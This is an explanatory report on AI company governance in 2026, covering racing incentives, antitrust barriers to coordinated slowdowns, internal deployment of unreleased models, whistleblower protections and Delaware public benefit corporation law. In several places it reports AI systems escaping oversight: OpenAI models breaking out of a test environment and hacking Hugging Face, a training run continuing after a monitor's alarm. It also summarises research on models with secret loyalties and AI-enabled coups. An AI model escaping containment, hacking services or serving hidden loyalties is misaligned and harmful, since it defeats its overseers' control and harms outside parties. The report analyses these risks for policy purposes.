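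OpenAI's pause in training that summer was a harder test. Fortune (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced monitoring, which *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (The Next Web) says adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, and it may have been right about its own systems. OpenAI's pause did not start a general slowdown.

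According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But the company decides for itself when to relax them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. So the leaders who are accountable if OpenAI loses to Anthropic or Google also decide how much safety is enough.

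### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing with it and start assisting it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes this promise and OpenAI's stated reason for it, the fear of a race late in AGI development without time for safety precautions.

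The 2018 text leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Its example of a typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the racing model's terms, OpenAI was promising to treat a trustworthy rival as if *e* were 0. A rival that believed the promise would have less reason to rush.

This promise is hard to believe because the Charter names no outside judge. OpenAI itself would decide whether the other project shared its values, was careful enough and was close enough to AGI, largely without seeing the rival's unreleased models. It could nearly always find an honest reason to answer no to one of these questions. If two careful rivals were equally close, OpenAI would also have to choose between them.

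The promise applies only if someone else gets close to AGI first. If OpenAI believes it has already won, as Brockman's September claim about AGI suggests, it has nobody to assist. If it were behind, keeping the promise would mean giving up much of the future income its investors had paid for, so the investors would have a strong reason to argue that the conditions had not been met. OpenAI is therefore most likely to keep the promise when it is so far behind that it expects little future income anyway.

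### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Any assistance would also require an agreement between competitors, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. According to the legal publication Lawfare, agreements to limit output are the classic example, and a detailed agreement about when to release AI models might look like one.

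Under antitrust law, sharing safety research is much less risky than agreeing on a release date. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Felstead lists other forms of cooperation, such as reporting accidents to each other. He argues that even a mistaken fear of prosecution could deter companies from working together. The US antitrust agencies made this problem worse in 2024 by withdrawing their general guidance on cooperation between competitors.

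On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. He asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said the work need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also expressed agreement.

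Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They hope to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the public exchange was part of an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to private companies agreeing among themselves to slow down.

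The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an essay and some approving replies amounted to an agreement, but their worry about a private deal is reasonable. Gan's common rule makes the race much safer by maximising the companies' combined payoff, which is also what a cartel does. The calculation leaves out users who have to wait for better medicine and everyone else who would suffer in a disaster. Companies that agreed to slow down could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high, and the public would find it hard to tell.

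In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Antitrust* panel, whose experts include former senior antitrust officials, considered whether companies need new legal protection to cooperate on AI safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed clearer guidance from regulators. Clearer guidance would help with joint testing but would probably do little for a joint slowdown, because even supporters of clearer permission often want to keep the ban on coordinating future products. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, supports protection for shared evaluations and for exchanging information about misuse, but argues in its *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) that companies that share their future output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect".

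The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also sets no limit on how fast its signatories develop AI, and it has no penalties, Gan notes. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, committing themselves to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race.

A government could set a limit itself, for example through licences, and companies could obey it without an agreement between them. Politicians have shown little enthusiasm for either approach. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

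## Founders, employees and AI kept for internal use

In the racing models, a company wants to release its AI before anyone else does, but a company with AGI might prefer to keep it for internal use. Rivals could rent a released AGI to help them catch up, and the company might make more money by using the AGI itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety research group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

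AI companies use most new models internally for some time. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies now have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

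### When using an AI pays better than selling it

Stix and colleagues give two reasons for a developer to keep its best AI in-house. The AI could do the work of AI researchers, who are a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a company with a research staff of hundreds might gain the equivalent of tens of millions more researchers. Secrecy would also stop rivals from using the AI in their own research.

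Stix and colleagues consider a company whose algorithms improve enough each year to get the same performance from a third of the computing power, so that after *t* years the algorithms are 3^*t* times as efficient. If the company's AI raises the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, the company makes a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, though progress is only twice as fast. The improved AI can then take over the research and might speed it up again. But the calculation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips.

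The cost of those chips is also the best reason to expect companies to keep selling access to their AI. Suppose a company pays $60 billion a year for computing power and could earn $90 billion by using all of it to serve customers. With no other income, it must devote at least two-thirds of its computing power to customers to cover the bill. If investors put in $30 billion a year, it needs to devote only a third. If they put in $60 billion, it doesn't need customers. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans to release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, depends on investors in this way.

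A company can also pay its bills by selling last year's model while keeping this year's for internal use. Or it could sell what the AI produces, such as medicines or software, without letting anyone else use the AI. Developers will probably keep selling to the public for years because they need the revenue, but they can do that without selling their best system.

### What outsiders stop seeing

A company has an incentive to make its AI reliable because customers can leave if it isn't. Stix and colleagues argue that this incentive is weaker for systems used only inside the company. Researchers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff in a hurry have a reason to skip them. An internal AI may also have access to the company's code and computing power, and perhaps to the training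 of its own successor.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is speculative, because companies publish little about how they use AI internally. Some evidence has since come from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. The tighter controls that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face hack soon failed. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and the training run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's summary of Robinson's account, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

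Investors might notice before the public that a company was holding back its best AI, because they would see its computing bills rising faster than its sales. They would not necessarily object, because if the company told them that the AI was speeding up its research, they might value the company more highly and give it more funding, which would allow it to sell even less.

Regulators mostly begin to scrutinize an AI system when a company releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes current rules as requiring very little disclosure about internal development and use. The law may apply more broadly than regulators have tried to apply it. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover internal use.

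California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is an improvement, although each company assesses itself and the public does not see the summaries.

Without such reports, a government might miss a sudden advance. Outsiders can estimate a developer's progress partly from the chips it buys and the data centres it builds. But if an internal AI found much better algorithms, the company could advance rapidly on the hardware it already had.

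### Power inside the company

A developer could give its whole staff, certain teams, or only a few leaders access to its best AI. Restricting access makes the AI harder to steal but leaves fewer people who could notice someone misusing it.

Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of their company's newest system. The group begins with ordinary company work and gradually turns to its own aims. An executive who wanted to manipulate a government would normally need lawyers, lobbyists and analysts, any of whom might object or keep copies of the emails. An AI could do their work without involving anyone else.

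*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, takes this idea further. Someone who seizes a country has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. The paper describes three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey whoever runs the institution, even when the orders are illegal.
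- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer could train a model that appears to serve its users but really serves that person. If the model helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could have AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design that nobody else could match.

The head of a company might use an exclusive internal AI to hide a loyalty to themselves in the models the company sells to the army, then wait until the army depends on those models.

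There are good reasons to doubt that a company could use its AI to stage a coup. It would need a large lead over its rivals, because their AI could help expose the plot. Until the company's AI controlled real weapons, the government could also send the police to stop it. Heads of state may be a greater danger than chief executives because they already command an army. A company coup is still worth preventing, since it might be impossible to reverse once the new rulers no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

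Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and guard against tampering by their own senior staff. They also want companies to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no single group has sole access. They want governments to require these measures, buy AI from more than one supplier, and ban official AI systems that are loyal to individuals. Training AI to refuse illegal orders would preserve some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide when they disobey such orders.

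Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test each system for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, before anyone inside the company uses it. They also recommend that companies set rules for who may use it and for what, create an oversight board and a team to enforce those rules, share safety information with selected staff and government agencies, and make emergency plans with governments. These measures would help against carelessness but would do much less against a chief executive who could choose the oversight board's members. Outside audits therefore matter more for preventing a coup.

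#### Founders who don't need more money

Founders may care more about safety and how history will remember them than about another billion dollars. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, which is good evidence that they are not simply trying to get richer. But people who don't want more money may still want control, especially if they think they would use AGI more responsibly than anyone else.

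In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk that the company structure he wanted could give him absolute control over AGI. The email later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had said he did not want that control, but they told him it was still a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. They were right to ignore his stated intentions, because a founder can change their mind, or die and leave the company to someone else.

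### Staff who can refuse

Employees have sometimes changed what their company does by protesting or resigning. In 2018 thousands of Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Staff can also use this power to help an executive, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 when they threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned as chief executive.

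Employees' threats to stop work are effective because losing staff is expensive. Suppose ten engineers refuse to finish a dangerous project, and replacing them would take 60 days. If each day of delay costs the company $30 million, their refusal would cost $1.8 billion, giving the company a strong reason to listen. If AI could finish their work in two days, the refusal would cost only $60 million, and the company might let them go.

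Employees would still know things the public doesn't. Even a company that no longer needed its engineers might worry about what they could tell a journalist or a regulator. But as AI took over more of the work, fewer people would know what the company was doing, and what former employees knew would soon be out of date.

#### Shares as a reason to stay quiet

Employees usually earn their shares by staying for a set time, a process called vesting. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if their public warning cut the company's value by a tenth. Few warnings would do that much damage, but the engineer might also lose their job and any unvested shares.

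Departing OpenAI employees once had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been there. The company released former employees from the promise not to criticise it. But the threat of losing equity could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and outsiders cannot know how many warnings they missed as a result.

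Shares in a private company are also hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. OpenAI's exit documents had allowed it to exclude former employees from these sales, which could have left a critic with valuable shares they couldn't sell. Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a company valuation of $500 billion. Employees have a strong reason not to damage the price before such a sale. Once they have sold shares, they risk less of their own money by saying what they think, so regular sales or a stock-market listing may make staff more independent.

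#### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" reached more than 100 million people overnight. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

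Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, but greed doesn't explain his warning, because he attacked OpenAI too and the slower development he wanted would probably make that equity less valuable. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he sincerely feared the race, but weak evidence that Anthropic had already broken its promises.

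Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger kept working there, so Anthropic evidently tolerates some serious criticism from its senior staff.

Robinson's complaint was more about how OpenAI works. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his essay in The Atlantic, in which he wrote that releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". He had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or nuclear reactors from melting down. He concluded that the pressure for safety had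 to come from outside the company. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes calls from cynical readers for everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but critics who still own shares are usually arguing against their own financial interests, and those who have sold have less to gain from either praise or blame. It matters more whether others can check their claims. A regulator could find out whether a training run continued for two and a half hours after an alarm, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in the same way, even one from someone who has used the best models.

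Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, replied that the kind of information mattered a great deal. He is right, since leaking a model's design is a good reason to dismiss someone, but reporting a danger is a very bad one. OpenAI's statement did not make clear which of these was closer to what had happened.

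#### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger or a violation of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report problems internally.

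The protection applies only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who found a problem might not qualify. It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper or posts on social media, as Coxon did. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers dangers such as help with biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. An executive's quiet use of an obedient AI to gain political influence would probably fall outside the definition, though other whistleblower laws might protect an employee who reported a crime.

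### Is it good for the public if a company withholds a dangerous model?

In November 2026 Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates but did not say what share of the staff held this view. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Some people with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit first.

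In reply, OpenAI pointed to its stricter safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, as the Hugging Face hack illustrates. The models responsible were unreleased, so withholding them from customers did not protect Hugging Face. Whether withholding a model helps the public depends on what makes it dangerous and what the company does with it instead.

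| What the company does | Misuse by customers | Escape or sabotage by the AI | The company's advantage over everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the model | Most likely | Possible wherever it runs | Smallest, since others can use it too |
| Lets approved outsiders use it | Less likely | Possible | Smaller, if the outsiders are independent |
| Uses it only internally | Very unlikely | Possible, with fewer people watching | Largest |
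| Stores it without using it | None, unless someone steals it | Very unlikely | Small |

Suppose a model can design both new vaccines and new viruses. If the company withholds it, terrorists can't rent it, and that could easily be worth delaying the vaccines. But if the company also uses the model to build a more powerful successor, it is protecting the public while also gaining a private advantage from a system it considers too dangerous for anyone else.

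The company might say it needs the model for safety research. That could be a good reason, because a less capable AI may not be able to find the flaws in a more capable one. But a model that is good at safety research is probably also good at making AI more powerful, and outsiders can't tell how the company divides the model's time between the two.

Forcing the company to sell the model would remove much of its advantage, but it would also let terrorists use the model to design viruses. A safer policy would let independent scientists use the model for vaccines under supervision, and have outside inspectors check how much of the company's own use goes into building the successor. The company would have little reason to refuse these measures if it was withholding the model for the public's sake.

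## What company law asks of directors, and who can enforce it

When a board holds back a profitable model for the public's sake, the company's shareholders lose money and may sue. Whether they would win depends mainly on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), and much of the law that applies to them also applies to any other Delaware company.

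### Directors of an ordinary company

Directors of a Delaware company owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that loyalty means directors must act in good faith for the company's benefit, not their own, and care means they must inform themselves before they decide. Directors may not break the law to make a profit.

If directors meet these conditions, the business judgment rule stops a court from asking whether their decision was wise. A shareholder who accuses a board of carelessness has to show gross negligence, and even then the company's charter can protect the directors from paying damages. The law therefore protects both a board that bets everything on a new model and loses, and one that spends another year on testing while a rival takes its customers. The judge Lori Will (2026) explains in *Back to Basics*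 that the rule exists because directors would stop making honest bets if courts punished the ones that went wrong.

The rule lets directors choose how to serve shareholders, but they can't serve someone else instead. Will describes the interests of employees, customers and the community as "a means, but not an end". A board can pay its staff generously because loyal staff make the company more valuable, but it can't knowingly make shareholders worse off in the long run just to help the staff. Will argues that if a board could justify any decision by pointing to somebody who benefits, nobody could hold it accountable.

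Some law professors think Delaware law lets directors favour other people at shareholders' expense, or is unclear on the point. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, replies that the state's Supreme Court settled the question in shareholders' favour long ago. The court decisions support him. In 2010, for example, a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's owners had adopted to protect the classified advertising site's community-minded culture. But directors seldom have to admit that they are sacrificing profit, because they can defend almost any precaution as good for the company's reputation.

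### Selling the company

Directors have much less freedom once they decide to sell the company. In the 1986 *Revlon* case, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors then become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders" (quoted in Terrell 2024, *Revlon in Review*). The duty also applies when a company's break-up is inevitable.

In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press article, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to illustrate the problem. In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, they would have breached their duties by refusing to sell, because Musk had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

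*How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) argues that the board had more choice than that. It had adopted a "poison pill", a plan that lets a board block a buyer by making a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive. Until it signed an agreement with Musk, it could have kept the plan in place on the grounds that the price was too low or that Musk threatened the company's culture. It could also have demanded better severance pay for staff as a condition of signing. It did neither, and signed a deal that gave shareholders an average of 38% more than the market price and made the directors and executives a lot of money too.

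Bebchuk and colleagues are right that Delaware law did not force Twitter's board to start selling the company. But Gadinis's example shows why a board might feel it had no choice. A high offer makes it hard to argue that the price is too low, and directors who refuse it for the sake of public debate risk a lawsuit.

### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's company law set the rules for public benefit corporations, or PBCs (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*). Directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit specified in the charter. Anthropic's specified benefit is to build advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman.

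This duty is easy to meet. The directors must be informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning shares in the company does not usually count as a conflict. If directors without a conflict get the balance wrong, this does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter can therefore protect them from paying damages.

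Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to the people whose interests they are supposed to weigh. Those people have no "standing", the right to bring a particular kind of case. Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, but nobody can sue on humanity's behalf to make the directors weigh its interests. Someone injured by a model could still sue the company for compensation, but they could not ask a judge, before the injury, to make the board consider their safety.

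Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a national stock exchange, $2 million of shares if that is less. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made a lawsuit much easier. Before the listing, 2% of the company was worth more than $20 billion. Now a thousand people with $2,000 of shares each could sue together, or a charity could buy enough shares to sue by itself.

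Such a charity would probably lose, because the court would defer to any informed and reasonable decision. Most other shareholders would have little reason to complain about a dangerous release that made them richer. They might sue a board for being too careful, but the same deference would protect the directors.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a report on its public benefit and on the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses its own success. It doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it, unless the charter or bylaws require this. For example, a board could count the scientists who use its model without choosing a standard for measuring near misses. Gadinis expects stock-market investors to get more information by asking questions, though they will mostly ask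 about things that affect the share price.

### A profitable release that the safety staff oppose

Suppose a developer's shares trade at $100, and releasing its new model would raise the price to $200. The company's safety staff report that the model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and they want another year to fix the problem. No law forbids the release, and none of the directors has a conflict of interest.

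| | Ordinary Delaware company | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| What directors must do | Consider the warning and decide honestly what is best for shareholders in the long run | Consider the warning and balance shareholders' money, the people at risk and the stated public benefit |
| What they may do | Release the model, or wait for a reason connected to shareholder value | Release the model, or wait simply to protect other people |
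| What nobody can enforce | Concern for the people at risk beyond its effect on shareholders | Any particular balance, as long as it is informed and reasonable |

Either board could release the model. The ordinary company's board could also wait, because a deadly virus would bring lawsuits and new regulation. It would be in legal difficulty only if it recorded that nobody would ever trace the virus to the company, that shareholders would be better off with a release, and that it was refusing anyway. The directors of a PBC could safely record the same reasoning.

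Directors of both kinds of company must also try to monitor risks that are critical to the business, and a charter cannot excuse them from damages if they don't try. In *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) argues that verdicts against harmful products are turning product safety into one of these risks. One of his examples is *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the psychological effects of the company's GPT-4o model. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time in order to launch before a competitor.

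The monitoring duty would help if a board had no way of hearing from its safety staff, but much less if the board heard a warning from them, discussed it and still released the model. Shareholders may also find it harder to learn what the board knew. A recent Delaware law, Senate Bill 21, limits their right to inspect company records, according to Kennedys' *Reinforcing the shield*.

Directors of the two kinds of company have different options in a takeover. Suppose one bidder offers $200 a share in cash and plans to release the model immediately, while another offers $180 and promises to finish the tests first. An ordinary company's board could refuse to sell, but if it decided to sell for cash, it would have to accept the $200. A PBC's board could accept the $180 offer, citing public safety, though shareholders could still vote the deal down.

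Courts have had little chance to test these rules because few people have sued PBC directors for neglecting their company's purpose. The PBCs that listed before Anthropic, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are also all much smaller.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that listed companies tend to give up their social commitments over time, even when many shareholders want to keep them. They call this "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains their reasoning and applies it to AI developers.

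Suppose Maria owns 50 shares in an AI developer that runs safety tests. The shares trade at $100, and a bidder who would scrap the tests offers $120. Maria would give up her $1,000 gain to save the tests. But the company has billions of shares, so the bid will succeed or fail whatever she does, and she takes the money. Thousands of other shareholders reason the same way. The board expects this, so it scraps the tests itself to raise the share price before a bidder appears. Even without the threat of a bid, directors may do the same because they believe the law requires them to maximise profit.

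Hart and Zingales object to the view that companies should make as much money as they can and let shareholders give it to good causes. They argue that preventing harm is often cheaper than repairing it. For example, leaving coal unburned reduces pollution more efficiently than cleaning the air afterwards. Their argument is even stronger for the virus in the invented case, since shareholders' donations could not bring back the dead.

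The Harvard chapter argues that the greatest pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private when it appeared, came from staff and suppliers who owned shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Employees who earn only a salary usually want a stable employer, but employees with valuable shares have a reason to welcome risk. Superstakeholders also have more power than ordinary shareholders, because a developer cannot operate without engineers or computing power. The chapter's main example is the staff revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, during which Microsoft promised jobs to all the company's employees.

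According to the chapter, this explanation is partly speculation. OpenAI's employees stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed, but many may also have trusted Altman more than the directors who fired him. Still, even a board that can ignore its shareholders is not independent if the company's staff and main supplier can shut the company down.

Listing its shares exposes Anthropic to more of the pressure that Hart and Zingales describe. The founders' votes would probably stop a hostile bidder, so pressure from suppliers and from staff who own shares is more likely to matter.

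The chapter discusses giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets and avoids accidents. The board would need a measure of safety that managers could not easily manipulate. Such awards usually pay out after about three years, but the harm from research might appear much later.

A company could instead pay staff and suppliers in cash and raise the money through unusual kinds of debt. With one kind, the company doesn't have to repay lenders if it meets its social goals. Another kind carries low interest but turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, which reduces the other shareholders' stakes. Both would give shareholders a financial reason to protect the mission. According to the chapter, however, it is doubtful that enough investors would lend on these terms.

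### Is permission to refuse profit worth anything?

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, evidently values the legal permission not to maximise profit. In August 2026 he left to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation (PBC), and told The New York Times that it might make decisions against its purest financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). This permission also removes one cause of amoral drift, because directors can no longer believe, or pretend to believe, that the law forces them to maximise profit.

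But directors with similar permission have rarely used it. Many US states have "constituency statutes", which let directors of ordinary companies consider employees, customers and communities. Bebchuk, Kastiel and a colleague examined more than 100 acquisitions of listed companies under such laws between 2000 and 2019. When negotiating the sale, corporate leaders generally disregarded everyone but shareholders and themselves. The researchers conclude that these other groups have to rely on regulation for protection.

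PBC directors might do better, since the law requires them to balance these interests and their founders chose the form deliberately. But the people at risk cannot enforce that duty, so it works much like permission to consider their interests. It helps protect directors who already want to refuse a dangerous release from shareholders, but does little to change the minds of directors who want the money. Who chooses the directors therefore matters more, which is why OpenAI kept a nonprofit in control and Anthropic added a trust.

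### DeepMind and xAI

DeepMind tried to secure its independence after Google bought it in 2014. 9to5Google, citing the magazine 1843, reports that the two companies had signed an agreement giving an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind built. The board's membership was secret, but DeepMind's three founders were rumoured to be on it.

DeepMind's leaders later sought a more independent structure, with options including a partial separation from Google and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, and that a board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. An owner has little reason to give up control of what might become its most valuable asset, and DeepMind's leaders had already sold the shares that would have let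 them insist on independence.

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Google's chief executive. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. The public cannot tell whether the old agreement about AGI still applies, and cannot enforce it.

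Elon Musk gave his AI company, xAI, a public purpose when he founded it in 2023 by registering it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation (PBC). Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of the company's effect on society and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. On paper, these requirements were stricter than Delaware's.

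xAI gave up the status in May 2024, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports from state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly betraying its own public mission. Leaving would be easy in Delaware too. In 2019 the state still required the holders of two-thirds of the voting shares to approve a company's becoming a PBC, under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019). The current PBC rules require no special vote to adopt the status or to drop it. Unless the charter sets a higher bar, a founder with most of the votes and a willing board can turn a PBC back into an ordinary company.

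## A nonprofit in control of the company: OpenAI

OpenAI's public purpose would be harder to drop than xAI's was for Musk, because a nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors and must approve any change to that purpose. This nonprofit is a mission entity, which is a nonprofit or trust that has power over a company's board and is responsible for guarding the company's stated purpose. It has had legal control of the business since 2019. In 2023 its directors used that control to dismiss the chief executive, but he returned five days later.

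### From a charity to a business

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. It aimed to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so nobody could replace them for turning down a profit.

The nonprofit relied on donations, including $38 million from Musk, until its directors concluded that donations would not pay for the AI they wanted to build. In 2019 they moved the staff and research into a new for-profit company, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, explain that the nonprofit's directors fully controlled the for-profit and apparently had no obligation except to pursue the nonprofit's mission. A cap limited what investors could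 earn, and any excess would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the company, but had no seat on the board. It did not treat its investment as a donation when the board put that money at risk.

### Five days in November 2023

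The nonprofit's board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI, while Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley did not. On November 17 all the other directors except Brockman told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fried and Reiter think they dismissed him partly because they feared he was rushing products out and creating safety risks. Brockman resigned in protest.

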